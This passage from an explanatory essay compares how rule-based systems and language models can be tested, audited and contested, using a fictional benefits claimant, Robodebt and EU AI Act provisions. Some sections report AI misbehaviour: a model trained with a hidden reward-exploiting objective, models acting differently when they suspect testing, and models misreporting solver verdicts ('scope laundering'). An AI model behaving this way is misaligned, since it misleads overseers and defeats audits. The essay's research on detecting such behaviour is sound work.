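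An expert in the subject has to review the results, because only conflicts are certain to be errors. Redundant rules may do no harm until someone edits one and forgets the other, and a "missing" rule may concern a combination that can't occur. The program found rules that the cancer expert had overlooked. One of its false alarms, a proposed rule for a meaningless combination, led the team to realise that several yes-or-no conditions were different values of a single condition. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a similar program that also looks for unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules.

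For Ana's rules, the table for the decision on a claim would look like this:

| Low income | Resident | Excluded | Rule that applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | R2 | Eligible |
| Yes | No | No | None | Missing |
| No | Yes or no | No | None | Missing |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes | R4 | Refused |

This shows a gap in the rules, which don't specify what the office should do with people who aren't excluded but earn too much or live elsewhere.

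The check can't find the fault in R3, though. The program takes its conditions from the existing rules, and R3 has only one, being a student, so the table for exclusion would have only that condition. A condition that everybody forgot never gets a column, so there is no empty row for students with children, and the rules are consistent even though they are wrong.

If a programmer carelessly repaired the program by adding the rule "a student with a child is not excluded" without changing R3, the check would report a conflict between the two rules.

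### MYCIN against the specialists

To find an error like the one in R3, a tester has to compare the system with something outside its rules. This is hard in medicine, where experts often disagree about the right answer. An early evaluation of MYCIN was difficult to interpret because the experts disagreed and because it wasn't blinded, so their views about computers could have affected their ratings.

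*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a better test. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each recommended drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, which made ten recommendations per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all ten without knowing who had made them or that one came from a computer.

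| Source of the recommendations | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
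| Resident (doctor in training) | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so it's fair to conclude that it did about as well as good specialists on these cases. The test used only ten cases because rating 100 recommendations took the experts a lot of time. The physician chose hard cases, so MYCIN's 65% score doesn't predict how it would do with ordinary patients.

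The score also depends on disagreements among the raters. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's advice unacceptable. Counting missed infections avoids this problem, but doctors can then score well by prescribing too much. The patients' own doctors missed no infections, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

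Some of the best evidence that MYCIN worked came from an evaluation that treated it as a black box, so nobody had to read its rules. Testers could use the same design for a language model.

### Bugs in the reasoner itself

A program that uses a sound method of inference can still have bugs. This is a practical concern with SMT solvers, which engineers use to verify software. These solvers extend SAT solvers to numbers, text and other kinds of data. Researchers test them by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

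Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, swapped operators in existing formulas, for example "greater than" for "equals", and gave each new formula to two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4. If one solver answers that the formula has a solution and the other that it has none, one of them is wrong, so the tester can detect a bug without knowing the right answer. In a year of testing, they found 819 bugs that the solvers' developers confirmed. Of these, 184 were soundness bugs, in which a solver gives a wrong answer.

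Later campaigns found more bugs. *Once4All* (2025) reports 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, the successor to CVC4. Only four were soundness bugs, but three of the bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for over six years. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) reports another 37 confirmed bugs in the same two solvers, found in six months. In one case, Z3 wrongly answered that there are whole numbers a and b for which 12 = b × (a / 0.57936). Their product would have to be 6.95232, which is impossible for whole numbers.

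These counts are a poor measure of how often solvers go wrong in normal use. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the number of bugs a campaign finds depends partly on how thoroughly earlier campaigns have searched. Donaldson also isn't fully convinced that bugs in such tools are very dangerous in practice. But at least some of these bugs do affect real work. Winterer and colleagues note that, until shortly before their study, the applications that relied on SMT solvers had exposed nearly all the known soundness bugs.

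### Answers that come with a proof

Testers don't have to trust a solver that supplies evidence for each answer. If it finds a solution, anyone can put the values into the formula and check whether they satisfy it. If it reports that no solution exists, it can output a proof for a much simpler program to check.

For a SAT solver, the proof is a list of statements that each follow from earlier ones. Suppose the solver already has "A or B" and "A or not B", and adds "A". The checker assumes A is false. B must then be true by the first statement and false by the second. This is a contradiction, so A must be true. The proof is complete when the checker reaches a contradiction without assuming anything, which shows that the original formula has no solution.

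Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, designed a proof format that lists the earlier statements in the order the checker needs them, so the checker never has to search. A working checker can be written in 25 lines of Python. They also built another version of the checker and proved it correct with Coq, a program for computer-checked mathematics. Other researchers had tried to prove whole solvers correct, but those solvers were much slower than the best ordinary ones.

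One striking use of such proofs concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². Mathematicians had wondered whether one could divide all positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825.

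A computer can check a successful division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. The proof that no division works for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. Finding it took about 35,000 hours of processor time, on 800 cores over two days, and checking it took about 16,000 hours. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later confirmed the proof with their verified checker.

Nobody could read this 200-terabyte proof. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and they leave open whether a readable one exists. A tester needs to examine only the checker and the 19-line program that translated the question into logic. If that program were wrong, the proof would still be valid, but it would prove the wrong statement.

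The first office could attach a proof to every decision too, but Ana's would pass, because her refusal does follow from R1 to R4.

### Benchmarks and their answer keys

A language model has no list of rules to check for conflicts, so testers usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A high score can mislead if the questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from a subtler problem, in which the training data contain so many questions of the same type that the model can answer new ones by completing a familiar pattern. Answer keys also contain errors, and correcting them can change which model scores highest.

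The second office would probably want a benchmark made from real claims. If it took the answers from the first office's past decisions, the answer key would include the mistake in R3, and a model that correctly applied the exemption would be marked wrong. The benefits lawyer could work out each answer instead, which would avoid this problem but limit how many cases the office could afford.

### Tests that compare related cases

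Testers can sometimes find an error without knowing the right answer to any single case, because they know how the answers to two cases should be related. This is called metamorphic testing. Donaldson's team used it on compilers for graphics chips, where rounding rules are so loose that there is no single correct image. They altered graphics programs in ways that shouldn't affect the picture, then compared the pictures from before and after on the same device, where a large difference meant a bug. They found bugs in every combination of chip and driver they tested, including one that let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone.

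At the benefits office, one such relation is that adding a child should never make anyone lose the benefit. A tester can take 1,000 files, copy each one with a child added, and run both versions through the model. Every claimant who goes from eligible to refused reveals an error, and the lawyer doesn't have to decide any of the cases. The tester can also use other relations, such as that changing a claimant's name should make no difference. With a language model, the tester has to run each version several times and compare how often the two are refused.

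The first office's rules pass the test about children because they ignore children. Testers need a stronger relation to catch the error in R3. If an office refuses a resident student with low income, adding a child should make that student eligible. Only someone who knows about the exemption would think of this relation. Donaldson describes such relations as partial specifications, and they can omit an exemption just as R3 does.

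### What 3,000 correct decisions show

Suppose the second office's model decides 3,000 randomly chosen claims and the lawyer finds no mistakes. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, testers usually set the probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

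p ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000, the bound is 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 claims. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 cases less than 5% of the time. If the office decides 200,000 claims a year, this result is still compatible with 200 wrong decisions a year. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 cases without a failure, each with a known correct answer to check the model's answer against.

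The bound also holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the claims the model will process in use. Suppose that one claimant in 2,000 is an otherwise eligible student with a child, and that the model refuses all of them but makes no other mistakes. It still has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, because the sample may contain nobody like Ana. The bound would still be correct, since the failure rate is only 0.05%. But if the office then opens a branch near a university, where one claimant in 50 is such a student, the same model will have a failure rate of 2% there, 20 times the bound.

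A new version of the model or a change in how clerks write their notes can invalidate the bound in the same way. The cases also have to be independent, so 100 variations on each of 30 files don't count as 3,000 tests. Recent language models often infer that they may be in a test, and they may behave differently when they do, so test results are weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

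A tester who can read R1 to R4 needs far fewer cases. Only low income, residence and student status affect the decision, so eight cases cover every possible claimant, including those at the new branch. However, a tester who takes the conditions only from the rules will never try a student with a child. Adding the condition of having a child, which is in the regulation, makes 16 cases and exposes the error.

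This advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have over a billion combinations, so unless testers can show that most of the conditions don't interact, they can only test a sample, as with a language model. Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors.

### Proofs about neural networks

Testers can sometimes use formal verification to prove how a system behaves instead of checking a sample of cases, even if the system is a neural network. Suppose the office used a small network whose inputs were a few numbers, such as income and number of children. A verification program could take two copies of the network, give them the same inputs except that the number of children is one higher in the second, and search for values at which the first copy approves the claim and the second refuses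 it. If the program proves that there are no such values in the range it covered, then adding a child never causes the network to refuse a claim in that range that it would otherwise approve.

The search is difficult because of its size. In a common type of network, each unit either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so 50 units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes another approach, which converts some common kinds of classifier into logical circuits that give the same output for every input. If the conversion succeeds, a program can prove facts about the classifier's behaviour on all inputs.

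The second office's language model is hard to verify both because of its size and because a verification program needs a precise property to prove. "The model never refuses an otherwise eligible student with a child" isn't precise until somebody has defined which possible files describe such a student. Published proofs about networks therefore tend to concern numerical properties, for instance that slightly changing a picture's brightness won't change its label.

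The software that runs a large model is easier to specify, because the mathematics defines exactly what the network should compute from its weights and the text so far. Donaldson and colleagues recently began a project called Keystone, which aims to prove that fast software for running language models does this computation correctly. If they succeed, an office could be sure that a refusal came from the model and not from a bug in the program running it, though the model could still be wrong about Ana.

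## Can an auditor reconstruct and contest a past decision?

Suppose Ana learns about the exemption for parents a year after her refusal, and appeals. By then the first office may have corrected R3 and the second may have a newer model, so testing either system would show only how it would treat her today. Whoever hears the appeal has to reconstruct last year's decision by establishing what went into it and how the system got from there to a refusal. For Ana to contest the decision, somebody must also have the power to change it.

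### What each office must have kept

| | First office (rules) | Second office (language model) |
|---|---|---|
| The case | Ana's whole file as it stood that day | The exact prompt, including her file, the clerk's note and the office's standing instructions |
| The knowledge | The version of R1 to R4 then in force | The regulation and any other documents the system retrieved |
| The program | The version and settings of the inference engine | The model version, the software that ran it, and the sampling settings, including the random seed |
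| Outside information | Answers from other databases | Every tool call and what it returned |
| The reasoning | The derivation trace, or enough to regenerate it | The full chain of thought |
| The people | Who signed the refusal, and what they saw | The same |

The first office needs the whole file as it stood when the claim was decided, not just the facts in the trace. Under negation as failure, the system treats a fact as false if it can't prove it, so a missing entry can decide a claim. If a clerk has since filled in that entry, an auditor can't use the current file to explain last year's decision.

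The first office's records are also easier to keep. Its rules may change a few times a year, and one stored copy of each version covers every claim decided under it. The second office has to store a new prompt and chain of thought for each claimant, and both contain a lot of personal data that it may be under pressure to delete.

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a stricter rule for AI agents: no lasting change takes effect until the system has written a record of it. The record has set fields for the claim, the evidence, what was tested, what is missing and the verdict, and later corrections add to it without overwriting anything. They compare it to a flight recorder, which lets people investigate a crash but doesn't fly the aircraft. The paper presents a design and reports no experiments. If a language model fills in the fields, the record could be as unfaithful as the paragraph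 of reasons Ana received, but it would be dated and hard to rewrite after she complained.

### Running the decision again

The first office can rerun Ana's claim with last year's file, rules and engine and get the same three-line derivation, because this kind of engine always gives the same result for the same inputs. If the office uses the corrected R3 by mistake, she comes out eligible and the refusal looks inexplicable. Running both versions is still useful, because the office can then compare what happened with what should have happened. A constraint solver is less predictable, and a rerun might give Ana a different hearing date if the solver works under a time limit or on several processors at once.

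The second office may be unable to rerun the claim if its supplier has withdrawn the model. Even with the same model and the randomness turned off, the answer can change, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ usually gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A busy server groups requests from different customers, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions.

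For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software so that the grouping of requests no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. Exact replay is therefore possible, but engineers have to build the system for it in advance.

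If the second office did that and the rerun matched last year's output word for word, the match would prove that the stored record is genuine and complete. It wouldn't reveal the reason for the refusal, because the rerun produces the same chain of thought, which is no more faithful than it was the first time. The first office's replayed derivation does give the reason, at least in the sense that it shows which rules led to the refusal.

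Exact replay is still useful at the second office because it gives the auditor a fixed starting point for experiments, such as deleting the clerk's note. If repeated runs give different answers with nothing changed, that is itself a finding. The claimant could reasonably argue that an office shouldn't decide her entitlement by something close to a lottery, whatever the reason behind any single run.

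### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including decisions by public authorities on benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (*Official Journal of the European Union*, 2026) postponed many of these duties, so older guides often give the wrong dates.

| Article | Requirement for high-risk systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
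| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 13 | The deployer (the organisation using the system) can interpret its output, and gets instructions covering its limits and its logs | The same dates |
| 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the person it affects | 2 August 2026 |

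Systems in use before these duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An office that refused Ana in December 2026 would not yet have had to log anything under Article 12.

Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. It is unclear whether Ana could rely on the right before then.

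Even when the logging duty applies, it may not help Ana much. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for the logs, and individual appeals aren't among them: spotting risks and major modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so it doesn't specify that a benefits office must keep the rule version or the prompt. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's company guide *Record-Keeping*. Ana appeals after twelve months, so the log may be gone unless another law requires the office to keep its files longer.

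Article 86 is closer to what she needs. Austria's social affairs ministry points out in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The text on RGPD's *Article 86* page entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, "we refused you because you are a student" arguably satisfies this, and it wouldn't lead her to the exemption. Gyevnar and colleagues report a related worry that explanation rights in general could permit poor automated decisions as long as people get some explanation, even one they can't use to challenge the result.

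AlgoSoc has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical impact alongside the similar right in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. That older right may be stronger for people subject to fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over an algorithm would not be enough. The phrase "actually applied" seems to require faithfulness. A language model's written reasons might not meet that requirement, and neither would a bare listing of R1 to R4.

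None of the three articles favours rules or neural networks. The new Annex XIV lists "symbolic AI and expert systems" beside machine learning. It sorts AI systems by technology so that certifying bodies can show which kinds they are competent to assess. Compliance will often be easier for symbolic reasoners, since their derivation traces are simple to log.

The Act's scope may matter more than these articles. Its definition covers systems that infer how to generate outputs. Its introduction gives logic-based approaches as an example, but excludes systems that execute rules defined solely by people. A lawyer could argue either way about an engine with four hand-written rules. If the first office's system is simple enough to fall outside the Act, neither the duty to keep logs nor Article 86 will apply to it.

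### What developers disclose about chains of thought

The second office can store a full chain of thought only if its supplier provides one. OpenAI has shown users a summary instead of the raw text since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and Anthropic and Google began offering summaries in 2025. Developers have reason to withhold the raw text, since competitors could train their own models on it and it can contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. An office may therefore have only a summary on file, and that summary may omit the line "no exemption applies".

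Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made public by mid-October 2026 with five things they think every leading developer should disclose:

- access for qualified outsiders to raw chains of thought and to relevant details of the model's architecture
- how readable the chains of thought are
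- how they score on several kinds of faithfulness test
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system
- how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone

All three developers got "full" for the last item and "partial" for the other four. A partial mark typically means the developer covered only one domain or method, published its results in a research paper instead of a model's documentation, or gave summaries instead of raw data. The developers also define and measure these things differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Most of the figures come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat.

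Some outsiders get access to raw chains of thought. The developers who took part in a pilot risk assessment by METR, a non-profit evaluator, shared theirs under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Davies and Bearman want evaluators, governments and accredited researchers to have it.

Disclosure doesn't always prevent the problems it reveals. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, but released the model anyway. Even full marks on all five items would only describe a model in general. Ana's tribunal might learn from them how far to trust a chain of thought from that model, but they wouldn't give it access to the one from her case.

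### How much access auditors need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, so the auditor can trace and alter the computation. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

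In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in a language model. They first trained it on invented documents about quirks in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks, and it went on to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents. In effect, it had learned to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly.

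Four teams then looked for anything concerning in the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data worked out the objective by a mixture of questioning the model, examining its internal features and searching the data. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find it.

Four teams are too few to generalize from, and the fourth lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. The teams were also looking for a general tendency, which is harder than checking whether a particular clerk's note affected a particular refusal. A black-box auditor could check that by deleting the note and running the model again. But an office that rents its model normally has neither the weights nor the data, like the fourth team, and Ana has even less access, because she has a single answer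 and can't send the model anything.

### Reasoning in a format that a program can audit

If auditors have to rely on the written steps, a program that could check them would help. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a small language model to write each step like a line of computer code, with a name from a fixed list, its inputs and its outputs. The model still carries out each step itself, since nothing runs the code, but a program can count and compare the steps.

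One test used medical scores that a doctor would calculate from a patient's notes by following a list of rules. The model lists the rules, then looks up the patient's data for each one, decides whether the rule applies, and adds up the points. An audit might check that the number of "evaluate rule" steps equals the number of rules on the list. If the numbers differ, the model has probably skipped a rule.

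The format did not make the model less accurate. With it, the model got 43.2% of the rule-based scores right, compared with 38.4% for a model with the same training that reasoned in ordinary text. In each of the four main audits, between 13% and 20% of the traces that could be checked failed. Answers were right 21% to 26% of the time when the trace failed an audit, and 46% to 48% of the time when it passed. A failure is therefore a good reason to send a case to a person. Passing an audit is not enough to trust an answer, since more than half of the answers that passed were wrong.

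Other audits were less informative. On medical formulas, 49% of traces failed a check for exact arithmetic, but their answers were right as often as the rest because the benchmark accepts small numerical differences. Leng and colleagues also tried flagging traces whose sequence of steps was unusual. On the rule-based scores, answers from the least typical third of traces were right much less often than those from the most typical third. This pattern disappeared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had only prompted to use the format.

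At the second office, such a format could have steps for listing the exclusions, listing the exemptions to each one, and checking each exemption against the file. A program could catch a trace that lists the exemption for parents but never checks it. It would miss a trace that never lists the exemption, because the count compares two parts of the model's own text. Catching that omission would require the benefits lawyer to supply the list of exemptions. The audits also don't test faithfulness, so the clerk's note could still have caused the refusal.

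### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government claimed back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people with a calculation simple enough to do by hand. The scheme, known as Robodebt, took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, unless the person supplied better figures. If that average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the system calculated a debt.

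A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits for the other half and truthfully report no income. Their earnings for the year, A$26,000, average A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat them as if they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and issue a demand for repayment. The law based entitlement on actual earnings in each fortnight, so the average was not evidence that someone with irregular work owed money.

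This reasoning is about as traceable as a system's can be. An auditor with the tax figure could reproduce any of the debts exactly. Most people who saw the division by 26 next to their own payslips would also have noticed the mistake, unlike Ana with R3.

But people generally didn't see it. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found the first letters unclear and criticised them for omitting the helpline number. The letters asked people to confirm or update their income without properly explaining what would happen if they didn't. In practice, people had to prove that they owed nothing by finding payslips that could be several years old.

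Some people appealed successfully, but the scheme continued. The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes how tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. An appeal by the department would have led to a public ruling, but the department didn't appeal and kept using the method on everyone else. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts calculated this way would not be consistent with the law, but the people paying the debts didn't know that.

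The scheme ended after Victoria Legal Aid took Deanna Amato's case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was invalid. When the court approved a settlement for other victims in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

The department's decisions were reproducible for four years, but that gave the people affected very little protection. Whether they could contest a debt depended on who had the records, who could see the method, and whether a court or tribunal could make the department stop. Contesting a language model's decisions would have depended on the same things, and those decisions would have been harder to reconstruct.

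The simple rule mattered once the case reached court, because all these debts relied on the same division by 26 and one concession discredited them all. Similarly, if Ana's tribunal finds that R3 is wrong, the first office can rerun last year's files and identify every other parent it refused for the same reason. If the tribunal instead finds that the second office's model overlooked her exemption, somebody will have to decide the other parents' claims again, one by one, to find out who else was wronged.

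## What happens to transparency when a language model is joined to a logical reasoner?

The second office could also make its decisions easy to rerun if it used its language model only to translate the regulation and Ana's file into logic. A solver would then work out the result.

A language model joined to a logical reasoner is a hybrid reasoner. It still contains at least one step that people can't follow, so its transparency depends on where that step is and whether anyone can check the step's output.

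### Why engineers combine them

*A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Harmelen and ten Teije, 2019) points out that the two kinds of reasoner have largely complementary weaknesses. Collecting rules from experts takes a lot of work, which limits how much a knowledge base covers, and rules work badly with exceptions and noisy data. Learned systems are opaque and can treat similar inputs very differently. The first office's rules can't interpret a letter in which Ana mentions her daughter. The second office's model can, but it isn't guaranteed to apply the exemption.

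Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that accurate systems are not necessarily harder to understand, though many people assume they are. When data come as meaningful features, such as a person's age, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. For example, US courts predict reoffending with COMPAS, a proprietary program that needs more than 130 inputs, but a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes was equally accurate. An algorithm found those rules in data, so a learned system can be as readable as a hand-written one.

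Readable models can end up more accurate because they help people notice problems in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

This argument applies well to a completed benefits form, because income, residence, student status and children are already meaningful features and combining them doesn't require a neural network. It applies much less well to Ana's letter, because a person or program must first extract features from it. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages on images, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. The evidence from hybrids is less encouraging for open-ended questions in ordinary language.

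### A model translates and a solver answers

Suppose the regulation reads "a student is excluded unless the student has a dependent child". The model translates this as a rule that excludes any student who isn't shown to have a *dependent child*. When it translates Ana's file, it writes that she *has a child*. To a solver these are two unrelated labels, so under negation as failure it derives the following:

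1. Ana is a student (from her file).
2. Nothing shows that Ana has a dependent child.
3. Ana is excluded (from lines 1 and 2, by the translated rule).
4. The office refuses Ana (from line 3, by R4).

The proof is valid, but the refusal is still wrong. This error is harder to spot than the one in R3 because the translated rule includes the exemption, so a lawyer who read only the rule would approve it. The translation is the opaque step. Anyone can see that the model used two labels, but not why it did so.

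If the model translates the regulation once, the lawyer can review the result, and the office gets something like the first office's rules at a lower cost. But the model also has to translate a new file for every claim, and nobody will review all of those translations.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on real non-disclosure agreements. Five models had to decide whether, in strict logic, a statement follows from a clause, contradicts it, or does neither. The models either answered directly or first translated the clause and the statement into logic. After translating, they either gave the verdict themselves or left it to the solver Z3.

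| Model | Direct answer | Translation, then the model's verdict | Translation, then Z3's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Answering "neither" every time would have scored 48%. Z3 beat the direct answer only with Claude, and it did worse than the model's own verdict every time, partly because some translations wouldn't run. After three attempts at repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's translations were still unusable, though none of Claude's were. Other translations ran but included things that weren't in the source. For example, one model translated a clause about returning materials on request and added obligations that the clause doesn't mention.

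With the Z3 solver, Claude less often made the dangerous error of reporting that a statement followed when the right answer was "neither". It made this error in 20.3% of cases when it answered directly and in 3.9% when it used Z3.

The prompt told the models to reach a verdict by running the solver, but they sometimes reported a verdict that the solver did not give when the researchers ran it. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", and its rate ranged from 15.3% of cases for GPT to 52.5% for Qwen. In such cases, a log that says "the solver found" would mislead an auditor. An office can prevent this by having ordinary software call the solver and store its output.

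Legal texts also leave many assumptions unstated. One clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed", but doesn't specify that the agreement states that purpose. So it doesn't strictly follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solver should find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict, and that a lawyer should decide whether to accept them. In Ana's case, the solver might find the assumption that her child is a dependent child, which is the one that needs checking.

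Researchers have also tried to catch mistranslations automatically. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a text into logic, the logic back into text, and that text into logic again. If the two logical versions aren't equivalent, at least one of the translations changed the meaning. The check doesn't need a correct translation to compare against, but it can miss an omission. If the first translation drops the exemption, the text that comes back is "students are excluded", which translates into the same incomplete rule. Comparing the new text with the original could catch this, and Amrollahi and colleagues add a check on the language. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that round trips do not always reliably show whether the first translation was correct.

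A language model can also supply facts to a reasoner instead of translating text for it. In Allen, Chhikara and colleagues' *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026), the reasoner queries a language model separately on whether it can verify a basic statement and whether it can refute it. In a knowledge base about medicines with 228 stated and 712 inferred facts, the system found 92 contradictions, including an inference that opioids are not addictive. This gives a pharmacist a short list to check, but the model's knowledge is still opaque and may be wrong.

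### A solver checks the model's written steps

The language model can also do the reasoning itself while a solver checks each step. In Hu, Yang and colleagues' *LogicTrack* (2026), the model writes one step at a time, listing the step's premises, any background assumptions (such as "a father is a parent") and its conclusion. A model then translates the step into logic, and the solver tests whether the conclusion follows. A separate test checks whether the premises come from the original problem. If the step scores too low, the reasoning model gets the error report and tries again from that point.

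Hu and colleagues tried this with seven models on eight sets of problems, and it improved 133 of 168 measurements. On SARA, a set of questions about US tax law, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 73.2%, and the share of steps that failed the solver's check fell from 32.6% to 10.8%. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell slightly, from 77.9% to 77.2%, and its share of failed steps rose from 55.0% to 68.4%.

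The fall in failed steps is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, because the system makes the model rewrite a step until it passes the same kind of check used to count failures. But on the tax questions, checking only the premises or only the logic raised accuracy by about as much as checking both, for the two models tested this way. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the model a second try with feedback.

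A check can also fail because the translation was wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish translation errors from reasoning errors. The system translates each chain of thought twice, independently, with one translation made from a stricter restatement of the text. If the translations disagree, or if a harmless rewording makes the problem disappear, the system attributes the failure to the translation. Otherwise it reports the faulty step with evidence that a person can check, such as a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

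SymDiag scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1 when tested on 240 chains of thought that people had checked by hand. F1 is high only if a method finds most of what it is looking for and raises few false alarms. SymDiag did better than a language model asked to judge the reasoning, but it still made many mistakes. Translation errors affected 20.1% of cases before the system audited its own translations, and almost none after three rounds of auditing. However, Cui and colleagues count only syntax errors here. A translation that runs but means the wrong thing is much harder to catch, and both versions could leave out the same exemption.

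With a correct translation, a solver would reject the step "no exemption applies" in Ana's case, because the regulation and her file imply that one does. It might accept "students are excluded, so Ana is excluded" if the model cited only the first half of the regulation's sentence. The solver also checks only validity, not faithfulness.

### A solver reasons and a model explains the proof

In the third design, the solver produces a proof, and the language model then rewrites it in plain words for someone like Ana. Her understanding of the decision depends on the model's wording, but the decision itself doesn't.

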